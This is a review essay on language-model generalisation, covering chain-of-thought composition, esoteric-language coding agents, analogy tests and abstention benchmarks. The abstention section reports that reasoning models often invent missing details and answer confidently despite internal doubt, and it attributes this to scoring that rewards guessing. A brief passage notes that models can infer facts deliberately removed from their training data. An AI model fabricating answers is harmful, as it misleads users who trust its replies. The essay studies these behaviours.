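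Goedecke also objects that the puzzle requires computation rather than reasoning. A model that reasons at length can abandon one approach and try another, often after writing "wait", but the letter puzzle has a fixed procedure, so the model has no approaches to choose between. The experiments therefore test whether a model carries out steps in a new combination, but they don't test internal search.

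He also complains that the paper doesn't compare the models with people, who he says also rely on templates and do badly outside their own fields. The paper didn't test people, but an adult who had studied worked examples of the three trained pairs could probably rotate a word twice, because years of reading and arithmetic teach people to expect a symbol to mean the same thing wherever it appears. The small models had no such background, and three pairs of operations were not enough to teach them to expect this.

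### One learned step, used repeatedly

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Earlier theoretical work had shown that writing out steps lets a model carry out longer computations. Liang and colleagues ask when a model that has learned only single steps can solve a whole problem that never appeared in training. In one of their examples, a model that has learned only to translate English into French and French into German has to translate English into German.

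In their account, the model has one predictor and uses it at every step. The predictor takes the current state, which is the text containing everything the next step needs, and produces the next $k$ tokens. These become part of the state for the following step. After $T$ steps the model has its answer. The central result is

$$R_{\text{task}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the expected loss on the final answer when the model works from its own earlier steps. $R_i$ is the expected loss on step $i$ when the model starts from the correct state, and $B$ is again the largest possible loss. In words, if the model is good enough at every single step, it will be good at the whole chain, even though it has never trained on one.

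The proof is based on the first mistake in the chain. Until that point the model's states are identical to the correct ones, so it would have made the same mistake if given the correct state. The model always picks the most likely token. If that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half, and therefore a loss of at least $\log 2$. Averaged over the $k$ tokens of the step, the loss is at least $(\log 2)/k$. The final loss is at most $B$, which is $Bk/\log 2$ times that minimum. Summing over the possible positions of the first mistake gives the bound.

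The same reasoning gives a simpler rule for error rates. If a model goes wrong on 1 per cent of correct states at each of nine steps, it will go wrong somewhere in at most 9 per cent of chains. The bound on the loss is much looser, and improves on the obvious limit $B$ only if the step losses add up to less than $(\log 2)/k$. For steps of 20 tokens, this threshold is about 0.035, or an average of less than 0.004 per step in a nine-step chain. The result helps to explain why recombination can work, but it would rarely predict how well a particular model will do.

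The guarantee also assumes that one predictor serves for every step, that the written state contains all the information the next step needs and, most importantly, that the states in training come from the same distribution as the correct states in the full task. If the two distributions differ, Liang and colleagues add a penalty for each step, equal to the largest difference in loss between them that any predictor of the same type could show. When the steps themselves are unfamiliar, this penalty can be large enough to make the guarantee useless.

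Finite training data adds a further term, which grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T/n}$ for a chain of $T$ steps with $n$ training examples of each step. A chain four times as long only doubles this term, because examples of every step help to train the same predictor. The sum of the step losses can still grow in direct proportion to the number of steps. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which this happens and in which every mistake ruins the final answer. They do not cover reinforcement learning, another way of teaching models to combine steps, or search during use.

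### Longer chains and missing combinations

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on Atom-Task, a puzzle like the one with letters. It has six Greek letters and five operations: reversing a sequence, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling each letter, removing consecutive repeats, and moving the first letter to the end. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, on short chains and tested it on longer ones. Each training set had about 5,000 steps in total, but the number of chains varied. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

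| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 92 | 63 | 36 | 22 |
| 3-step chains | 99 | 96 | 89 | 79 |
| 3- and 5-step chains | 100 | 98 | 94 | 90 |
| 3-step chains, answers only | 76 | 30 | 11 | 5 |

A model trained on 3-step chains could therefore solve most problems three times as long if it wrote out its steps. Each prompt included one worked example, which may have helped, but removing it only lowered accuracy on seven steps from 89 to 83 per cent. When trained on a tenth of the data, fewer than 170 chains, the model reached 59 per cent at that length. With so little training, it must have relied heavily on what it had learned before.

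Accuracy still fell as the number of steps grew. In the nine-step test, 79 per cent of the answers were correct, but about 98 per cent would have been if each step had been as reliable as in the three-step test. Individual steps evidently became harder in longer chains. The lists of operations were longer than any in training, and repeated doubling could make the sequences longer too.

In another experiment, the team removed one operation from all the multi-step training chains and kept it only as a single step. This gap is similar to the missing pair in the letter puzzle, but the result was very different. On nine-step problems, accuracy ranged from 67 per cent when the missing operation was doubling to 87 per cent when it was reversal. When reversal was missing, a model trained without written steps got about 6 per cent right.

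The content of the written steps also mattered. In the standard format, the model wrote the current sequence and the remaining operations at every step. When Liang and colleagues removed this record, average accuracy fell from 85 to 68 per cent on seven steps, but by only about one point on three. Without the record, the model presumably has to work out its place from the original list, which becomes harder as the list grows. The size of the drop is uncertain because results for some operations varied a lot between training runs.

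The evidence from ordinary mathematics is weaker. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 30,000 worked problems and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 64 to 79 per cent when it trained on written steps, but fell to 19 per cent when it trained on answers alone. Llama2-7B scored 2.5 per cent before training, 39 per cent after training with steps and 8 per cent after training without them. The team then chose training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer, and accuracy hardly changed. They describe this as a shift within one family of problems, so the result shows that written steps help but provides little evidence about unfamiliar mathematics.

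### How both results can be true

Whether training covered every step only partly explains when new combinations succeed, so it does not fully reconcile the two papers. It explains some of the letter results, because a model trained only on shifts cannot know what the symbol for rotation means, and no method of combining steps would help it. It does not explain the failure on FROG, where training covered rotation in both positions and the model wrote down the current string and the remaining operation.

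Whether training carries over depends on what the model has learned to treat as a step. A person looking at the table sees one rotation step in two places. The model receives the whole text, including the original request, and no training text contained a request to rotate twice. It can fit its training data perfectly by learning a separate rule for each of the three pairs. The guarantee in Liang and colleagues' theory does not apply here, because the states in the test differ from those in training. Strictly speaking, it does not apply to their own nine-step test either, since no state in the three-step training data contained nine operations. The theory is consistent with both results, but it does not explain why training carried over in one model and not in the other.

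The training data may explain part of the difference. Five operations can form 125 different three-step chains, and the training set had only 1,666 examples, or about 13 for each chain. With so few examples of each chain, learning the operations is probably easier than learning every chain separately. Zhao and colleagues' models, by contrast, had three pairs to learn and many examples of each.

The amount of fine-tuning also differed. Qwen3-14B was trained on about three million examples of the letter puzzle, counting repeats, and Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 three-step chains. Long training on three pairs might have replaced a general ability to follow instructions with three fixed routines. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so it is not clear how much each contributed.

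Other evidence suggests that practice on puzzles can carry over to quite different tasks. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models with about eight billion weights on worked solutions to symbolic problems. Some problems required deduction, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. Others required predicting the next number in a sequence or finding facts that would explain a conclusion. They then tested the models on ordinary-language tasks, including solving detective puzzles and judging claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. Accuracy rose by up to 14.6 points, and practice in deduction helped most.

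It is less clear what the models learned from this practice. Two larger models wrote the worked solutions, and the team did not check whether the solutions were correct. Training on deductive solutions by Llama-3.3-70B gave the best average results on the ordinary-language tasks, although Llama could solve only a third of the deductive test problems itself. So the models may have benefited more from learning to work step by step than from seeing correct logic. The ordinary-language tasks were also new only compared with the fine-tuning data, since both fine-tuned models had already been pre-trained on ordinary text.

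### New functions in a prompt

In-context learning, which doesn't change the weights, raises the same problem. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) trained a model with 9.5 million weights on sequences of numbers. Each sequence listed inputs and outputs of a different function, so the model had to infer the function from those examples to predict the next output.

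The model did this very well within the mixture of functions it was trained on. In one experiment, half the functions depended on all 20 input numbers and half on only two. After 16 examples, the model predicted about as well as models specialised in one kind, and close to the theoretical best. So it could both recognise the kind of function and fit the particular one.

The researchers then trained a model on straight lines and sine waves, and gave it examples from a weighted sum of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when either the line or the wave dominated the sum. When both contributed substantially, the predictions became erratic and no longer fitted the examples. The model also did badly on waves with frequencies that were extremely rare in training. Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that it could select among familiar kinds of function but showed little ability to go beyond them.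 The sum is a new combination of familiar parts, much like rotating twice, but this model had to give each prediction directly and could not write down an estimate of the line before fitting the wave.

Later work found that large language models also tend to fall back on a similar function from pre-training when given examples of a novel one, according to Zhao and colleagues, who cite a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues. This fits the view of Tayyar Madabushi and his colleagues that a prompt directs a model to regularities it has already learned. The tendency is not a severe limit in practice if pre-training has covered a great many functions, and a large model's training texts are far more varied than lines and waves.

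### Facts that no training document states

Models can also combine evidence from separate training examples. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements about the distance from "City 50337" to known cities. The city was Paris, but none of the statements named it. Afterwards the models could often name the city, its country and foods commonly eaten there, without being given the distances again or writing out any reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues were concerned about safety because a developer who removes a dangerous fact from the training data may leave enough hints for a model to infer it.

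In a second task, the team trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names, then asked it two kinds of question it had never trained on. When asked to define a function, it gave the correct definition with an average probability of 43 per cent. The comparison figure, for giving the same definition when asked about one of the other functions, was 3 per cent. When asked for an input that would produce a given output, it was right 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent in the comparison.

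Applying one function to the result of another was harder. GPT-3.5 succeeded 23 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent in the comparison, even though its training included some combined functions. The low figure fits Liang and colleagues' finding that models combine operations poorly when they cannot write down the intermediate result.

The ability was generally unreliable, and the model failed to learn some of the functions at all. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the team compared them. Fine-tuning also worked better than putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt. That comparison is uneven because GPT-3.5 could not write out its reasoning about the examples in the prompt, and in one task the fine-tuned version had up to 32,000 relevant examples to learn from.

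The hidden facts were also things the models could already describe, such as a famous city, a coin's bias or division by three. A model could succeed by matching the scattered evidence to something familiar, as Yadlowsky and colleagues' model did with lines and waves. Treutlein and colleagues leave open how well the ability extends to more complex hidden structures.

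## Models and people on altered versions of familiar tasks

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, researchers who study commercial models cannot choose what the models are trained on, so they alter a task that the models do well and measure how far accuracy drops. The altered version needs the same reasoning but looks different or follows a different convention.

A simple case is the shift cipher, which moves every letter of a message n places along the alphabet. A reader decodes it by moving every letter back n places. *Embers of autoregression*, a study of GPT-4 and four other models, uses tasks of this kind because the procedure is the same for every n, although some shifts are much more common in text than others. *Reasoning or Reciting?*, by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023), uses addition in base nine, among other tasks. Every model did worse on the altered tasks than on the originals, but GPT-4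 lost less than the others, as Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado note in *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025).

### What a drop can mean

When a model scores lower on an altered version of a familiar task, the drop suggests that its success on the original depended partly on familiarity. A model that could only recite memorised answers would do no better than guessing on the altered version, so a drop alone does not show that the model was only reciting.

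A drop can also have causes that have little to do with reasoning. The tokenizer may split unusual symbols into tokens that were rare in the model's training data. Unclear instructions may lead the model to answer the ordinary question instead of the altered one. It may be able to use the new convention but lack practice, like a person who knows how base nine works and still writes 12 for 7 + 5 instead of 13. The alteration may also make the task harder for anyone.

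Researchers can check some of these explanations. To find out whether a model has understood a new alphabet, they can ask it which letter comes after k. They can also give both versions of the task to people. If $M$ is the model's accuracy and $H$ is people's, the useful figure is

$$(M_{\text{familiar}} - M_{\text{altered}}) - (H_{\text{familiar}} - H_{\text{altered}})$$

or how much more the model loses than people do. If a model falls from 90 to 50 per cent while people fall from 90 to 80, the excess is 30 points. This figure is not informative when a problem is so hard that both do badly on the familiar version, because neither has much accuracy to lose.

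### Programming in obscure languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026) applied the method to programming in *EsoLang-Bench*. They used 80 short problems, from adding two whole numbers to counting how many pairs in a list are out of order. A program had to pass six tests to count as correct. These problems are easy for current models in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in both languages, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 each missed one per language.

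The researchers then asked for the same programs in five languages that programmers invented as challenges or jokes. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, most of which move along a row of memory cells or change the numbers in them. To add the number in one cell to the next, a programmer writes `[->+<]`, which means "while this cell is not zero, subtract one, step right, add one and step back". A program that adds two typed numbers needs much more code, because it receives them as characters and they may be negative. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can read in four directions. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs are plays in which compliments stand for positive numbers and insults for negative ones. Unlambda has no variables, only functions that act on other functions.

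All five languages can express any program that Python can, but they are rare. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about 685,000 projects are tagged Python, 2,028 are tagged Brainfuck and 11 are tagged Shakespeare.

The fifth model was OpenAI's o4-mini. No model solved more than about 6 per cent of the problems in any of the five languages when the prompt included documentation for the language. Adding three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. Extra attempts also helped little. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.5 per cent with one attempt and 2.5 per cent when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. GPT-5.4 also had the best score, 11 per cent on Befunge-98, when it had up to five rounds to see what its program did and revise it. The models solved only problems in the easiest quarter.

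Examples may help more when a new language resembles a known one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* tested four other obscure languages, including Pyth, which derives from Python. Sharma and Chopra report that examples raised accuracy on Pyth from 17 to 31 per cent in that study.

The March version of *EsoLang-Bench* argued in its abstract that high scores on standard programming tests "increasingly reflect memorization rather than genuine reasoning". The researchers had also tested coding agents, which are models equipped with software that lets them edit files and run programs. These did about twice as well as models given only prompts, and the EsoLang-Bench website lists a top score of 13.8 per cent, by OpenAI's Codex on Brainfuck. Tools seemed able to fix only a small part of the failure.

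### The same languages with better use of tools

About three months later, in June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) overturned that conclusion. The paper tested six agents on four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. An agent worked through all 80 problems in one session. It could run programs any number of times, keep its files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three answers per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

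| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, best result without an agent's tools | GPT-5.4, as an agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6, as an agent | Claude Haiku 4.5, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6 | 99 | 15 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11 | 100 | 80 | 5 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 3 | 100 | 70 | 8 |

Given these results, rarity alone is unlikely to explain the earlier failures. Sharma and Chopra had linked the zero score on Whitespace to the scarcity of Whitespace code, but Whitespace was the easiest language for the weaker agents. Brainfuck, by far the most common of the four languages, was the hardest or joint hardest for five of the six agents. Some of the difficulty must come from the languages themselves, and some from having to write programs with little chance to see what they do.

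The strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, a technique called metaprogramming, instead of writing that code directly. To add two integers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the tests. It then wrote a Python generator, whose output was about 24,500 characters long and passed. In Python, the agent could name memory cells and reuse a routine for printing numbers, so it no longer had to track every step along the row of cells.

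Nobody had told the agents to use generators, but doing so accounted for much of their success. When Sharma and colleagues forbade it, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. The two studies together show how much feedback, tools and generators can improve a single model's results. GPT-5.4 solved 2 Brainfuck problems with documentation alone, 5 with a few rounds of feedback, 29 by hand with an agent's tools, and 79 with generators. The set-ups also differed in other ways, so the exact effect of each addition is unknown.

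Writing a generator may have made the task more familiar to the agents, but they still had to know what each Brainfuck command does for it to work. People learning a new language also rely on the ones they know. A more serious concern is that a model may have trained on published tools that generate Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues cannot inspect the training data and do not claim that the languages were new to the models.

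They also tried to pass the technique on to weaker agents. Written advice to build a generator made almost no difference, and Sonnet solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. When the researchers supplied a small library of Python routines for building generators, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Haiku only went from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini therefore seem to have lacked the ability to build a generator on their own. Gick and Holyoak's students had instead lacked the idea, and often solved the tumour problem as soon as someone hinted that the general's story might help.

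Opus improved as the researchers let the agents run their programs more times, but Haiku stayed near the bottom. All six agents score within 7 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real Python projects, but their averages on the obscure programming languages ranged from 11 to nearly 100 per cent.

These comparisons use the models' own Python scores as the baseline. A Python programmer new to Brainfuck would also be less accurate in it, so it is unclear how much of the original drop was specific to models.

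### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers have disputed how older models compare with people on a much smaller puzzle. If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and to 57 students, and GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without training on them. Many researchers reject such claims, according to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*.

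Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was drawing on similar material in its training data, so they shuffled the alphabet and, in some puzzles, moved a letter two places instead of one. GPT-3 did worse. One of these puzzles uses an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t and later has the letters q a h v g m in a row. In it, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. After v come g and m, so the last letter has moved two places. After f come z and t, so the answer is k w b t. In the ordinary alphabet, the same puzzle would turn a b c d into a b c f and i j k l into i j k n. Someone who slipped back into the ordinary alphabet halfway through would move f to h and answer k w b h.

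Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported similar failures in early 2024. Their fuller study that November, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared 263 people recruited online with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lewis and Mitchell reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people remained accurate, but the models got much worse. The models probably hadn't misunderstood the instructions, because they could usually identify which letter came before or after another in the new alphabet. On more complex puzzles, people and models both did badly even with the ordinary alphabet, so the comparison was less informative.

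Lewis and Mitchell also altered a puzzle in which the solver fills in the missing number in a grid. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models, so unfamiliar symbols do not always cause trouble. Moving the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position greatly reduced the models' performance but not people's. This may be because the models were trained to predict the next token, and the answer comes next in the text only when the blank is last.

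Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to the early criticisms with a different explanation. Solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires finding each letter's position, and language models were known to be bad at counting through lists. So they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to look up positions. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles with one-place moves and 30 of 60 with two-place moves. This was not significantly different from about 200 people's accuracy, and much better than GPT-4 without code. A second shuffled alphabet gave nearly the same results, which makes it unlikely that the model had seen the answers in training.

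The model's mistakes were also fairly similar to people's. In one puzzle, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Webb and colleagues found that 46 per cent of the model's errors followed a valid alternative rule like this, compared with 39 per cent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

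However, the experiment does not isolate counting. The researchers told GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, while GPT-4 with code also wrote out its reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement. One type of puzzle, where the model had to continue a sequence after a two-place jump, provides better evidence for the counting explanation. GPT-4 with code got nine out of ten of these wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the jump.

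Lewis and Mitchell tested models that had to answer at once, because the original claim was about such models, and found that people transferred the skill more reliably. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could often find and apply the rule when it could work through the puzzle and look up positions. Both results can be true because the test conditions differed, and neither supports a claim about all language models.

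In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like People Can?* (2024), Claire Stevenson and colleagues gave children, adults and models simple letter-string puzzles, first in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet and finally with a list of symbols. The children and adults handled the change easily, but the models did not. Rarity in the training data seems a poor explanation for their difficulty with the Greek puzzles, since the models had probably read far more Greek than the children had.

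All of these results predate the current models that reason at length before answering. Such a model could probably handle the shuffled alphabet easily if it could run code, given how well GPT-4 did in early 2024 and how well GPT-5.4 handles obscure programming languages. The GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 results do not show whether it would match people when it has to answer immediately.

### Choosing an unusual tool

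Gopnik's argument that models pass on knowledge but do not innovate rested partly on another altered task. Yiu and colleagues asked people and models how to draw a circle without a compass, offering a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom and a stove. The ruler is associated with a compass, but only the teapot could be used to draw the circle. Adults chose the useful object 96 per cent of the time, children 85 per cent, GPT-4 76 per cent and GPT-3.5 59 per cent. When asked only which object went best with the usual tool, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

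Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new questions and added a second tempting wrong answer to each. In one, the task is to keep warm without a jacket, given a bowl, boxer shorts, curtains and an umbrella, and the correct answer is the curtains. The 100 people who took part averaged 85.8 per cent. GPT-3.5 averaged 38.7 per cent across all its settings, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and GPT-4o averaged 74.5 per cent. When prompted to assess each object before choosing, GPT-4o reached 85.0 per cent, which the researchers call human-level performance.

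The written assessments suggest that GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 because it could apply the same facts to a new purpose. When asked how to carry water without a glass, GPT-3.5 usually rejected a swimming cap because caps keep water out, and it got the question right 10 per cent of the time. GPT-4o answered that an upturned cap would hold water in, and it was right every time.

This score can reasonably be called "human-level", but only roughly. It comes from ten runs of GPT-4o with this prompt, and the comparison is uncertain enough that the real difference could be several points either way. Runs of one model also tend to repeat the same mistakes, so ten runs are not equivalent to ten people.

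In *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025), a longer account of the work, Gjerde and his co-authors dispute how Yiu and colleagues interpreted their figures. GPT-4 had been about 9 points behind the children, but the children were more than 10 points behind the adults, and nobody concluded from that gap that children cannot innovate. The paper also reports a second experiment with five extra objects to choose from, which made the task harder for people and models, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did well above chance. Showing pictures of the objects instead of their names had little effect on people or GPT-4o but lowered Claude's accuracy, so Claude's success depended more on how the objects were presented.

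Models can now innovate, if innovation means recognising that a familiar object would serve an unfamiliar purpose. Yiu and colleagues allowed for this in their paper's full title, which describes what models "Cannot (Yet)" do. But the questions cover only part of what an inventor does. The swimming cap is already on a list of four objects, whereas a person with no glass has to think of it among everything in the house. Text also describes what caps and curtains are made of, so a model can answer correctly by combining known properties in a new way. Testing Gopnik's point about discovering things that nobody has written down would take a different kind of test.

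### Information that the solver never has to find

All these tests give the solver the information it needs. The shuffled alphabet is in the prompt, the documentation explains how Befunge-98 works, and one of the four objects will work. A solver can get full marks without asking a question or looking anything up. The scores therefore measure how well a solver transfers what it knows, but not whether it would notice that something was missing.

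The coding agents are a partial exception, because they chose which programs to run and learned from the results. But their score counts solved problems and does not show whether each run was a good test of what the agent was unsure about. To measure information-seeking, an experimenter would have to withhold some information the solver needs. In the letter puzzle, for example, the experimenter could mention a shuffled alphabet without printing it, then see whether the solver asks for the order or uses the usual one.

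## Noticing that information is missing, and choosing what to ask

A solver who gets the letter puzzle without its shuffled alphabet has to notice that something is missing and then choose a question that would reveal it. A person or model can be good at one of these and bad at the other. A new employee may know that he is missing something without knowing what it is. A language model may choose excellent questions when a game requires them but never ask one when a user leaves something out.

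### Questions that lack an answer

A dog's owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. Nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain abstention, which means withholding a definite answer. A reply counts as abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out what makes the question unanswerable.

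The team collected more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets and tested 20 models. Some questions omit a detail, as the dog owner's does, or leave it unclear what the user wants. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The researchers made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, so a word problem might become only a question about how many apples are left.

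The main measure was how often a model abstained when it should have. This ranged from nearly always, on one set of questions with no known answer, to almost never, on a set of medical questions called MediQ. Size made almost no difference on average, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights. The models rarely abstained when they should have answered, so their main error was answering when they should have abstained. A language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels on only 88 per cent of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

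Kirichenko and her colleagues found that training models to reason made them less likely to abstain, that is, to withhold a definite answer when information was missing. They compared two models fine-tuned for reasoning with the models they came from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24 per cent on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where such training concentrates. The reasoning models often made up the missing detail, and sometimes they gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on reasoning problems but generally reduced abstention further. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but fail to tell the user when it is not. If that is right, these models often detect that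 information is missing but do not act on it.

Two models are a small sample, but another comparison suggests the same cause. The developers of the Tülu 3 models released a copy after each stage of post-training, so Kirichenko and colleagues could see what each stage did to a base model with 8 billion weights. Post-training as a whole increased abstention, though not on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, reduced abstention. The later stages of training therefore have opposing effects, so it would be wrong to say that next-token training makes models overconfident and later training corrects this, or the reverse.

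A carefully written instruction also made the models abstain more often. The team doubts that this solves the underlying problem, but the result suggests that models can abstain more often than they do by default. All the models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates probably do not apply to 2026 models.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 5 per cent sure of an answer earns 0.05 points on average by guessing and none by admitting doubt, so it scores best by always guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to a student guessing in a hard exam. They argue that pre-training produces some false statements because a model cannot always tell them from true ones, and that models keep making them because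 developers optimise for tests that reward guessing.

A penalty for wrong answers would change the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is better than nothing only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. Kalai and colleagues want the best-known tests to penalise wrong answers in this way. They think adding separate tests for false statements would do little while the main leaderboards still reward guesses. Giving partial credit may not remove the incentive to guess either. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the WildBench test grades replies on a ten-point scale, but under its guidelines "I don't know" would apparently score below a fair reply with minor fabrications.

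The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning. If the grader rewards only correct final answers, training reinforces lucky guesses but never admissions of doubt. This could explain why the last stage of Tülu's training reduced abstention.

This kind of scoring rule does not fully explain the case of the dog, because it does not favour guessing the dog's weight when no answer is correct. More likely, nearly all the practice problems had answers, and the model used the same approach on a question that had none. If so, the remedy is to include unanswerable problems in the training, which Kirichenko and her colleagues also recommend.

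### Picking the missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests models on problems where learning one more fact is enough to find the answer. The model has to pick a useful question from a list. For example, a problem might say that Janet had some eggs and ate one, and ask how many she has now. The model should ask how many eggs Janet had at first. Asking how many she ate would be useless, because the problem already gives that number.

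A reliable way to find missing information is to work backwards from the question. If a problem asked what Janet earned from her eggs, the solver would need the number she sold, which depends on the number she collected, and so on back to a quantity that the text neither gives nor implies. Li and her co-authors used the length of this chain as one measure of difficulty. Longer chains lowered accuracy more in the logic problems than in the planning problems, which suggests that models do not use the same method for both.

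The best models picked a useful question for more than 80 per cent of the school mathematics problems but only 40 to 50 per cent of the logic and planning problems. Part of this difference comes from the length of the lists they chose from, which averaged three or four entries for mathematics, 38 for logic and 46 for planning. The planning task was to rearrange stacks of blocks without knowing exactly how they were arranged at the start. More importantly, models often chose badly on problems they could solve when no information was missing. In the planning problems, they also tended not to choose "not sure" when the researchers offered it.

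The ability to solve the complete problems correlated with picking the right question, more strongly for some kinds of problem than for others, and Li and her co-authors conclude that reasoning ability helps up to a point. They did not compare one model before and after reasoning training, so their results cannot measure the effect of that training. But a benefit from reasoning here would be compatible with the drop in abstention. A list of questions, unlike the dog owner's message, already suggests that something may be missing, and the rest of the task is a search through the rules, which is the kind of work reasoning models are trained to do.

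### The plucked chicken

Missing information is harder to notice when a description seems complete. Armstrong, who claims that models lack strong generalisation, gave an example in 2026 based on an old story about Plato. In the story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, so Diogenes plucked a chicken and presented it as a man.

Armstrong retold the story to Claude Fable 5 without mentioning a chicken. In this version, a scientist has defined humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this one is no real human because it is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener replies that the creature fits the definition and that it would be wrong to exclude it. When Armstrong asked who was correct, Claude sided with the second listener, taking the creature to be a person. It recognised the story of Plato and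 Diogenes and remarked that the first listener should have fetched a plucked bird, but it did not consider that he might be holding one.

Claude failed in a similar way to Gick and Holyoak's students, who had read the general's story but did not connect it with the tumour problem. Claude had the relevant story in view but did not use it to question the description. In the sensemaking model's terms, Claude elaborated its frame when it should have questioned it.

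One anecdote can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens or whether people would do better. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading, since "fellow" usually means a person. Most readers would probably make the same assumption. A commenter on his essay pointed out that anyone watching Diogenes could see the chicken, whereas Claude had only a few words chosen to hide it. Armstrong replied that somebody or something must describe a scene before a language model can reason about it, and that descriptions will fail in unfamiliar situations.

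An experimenter could turn the example into a test by writing many such descriptions, some of people and some of things that only sound like people, and giving them to models and human participants. The score would be how often each questions a description when it should, minus how often each does so without good reason.

### Needing context to find context

In the LessWrong discussion of Howard's interview, the commenter who objected to talk of training distributions raised a similar worry. They think most failures of current models come from a lack of context, meaning information about the problem, what the user wants and what has already failed. They treat Claude as smarter than they are whenever it knows everything relevant, but say it never does.

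The commenter argues that letting the model collect its own context, by reading files or asking questions, runs into a cold start problem. A model is unreliable until it has enough context, and choosing which context to fetch requires judgement, so it chooses unreliably and everything it does afterwards suffers. The commenter therefore writes long, detailed instructions and takes the model through a fixed sequence of stages. Claude then does remarkable things, but the preparation is often more work than the task. Another participant wondered how much of the achievement belongs to the person who supplies the context, since finding it is a large part of solving a problem.

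The argument describes a real danger, but it does not prove that a model must fail. New employees face the same cold start, and most of them get past it. Their first question only has to help them choose the next one slightly better. A poor start therefore leads to failure only if early mistakes worsen later choices faster than new answers improve them, which an experiment can measure.

### What a question is worth

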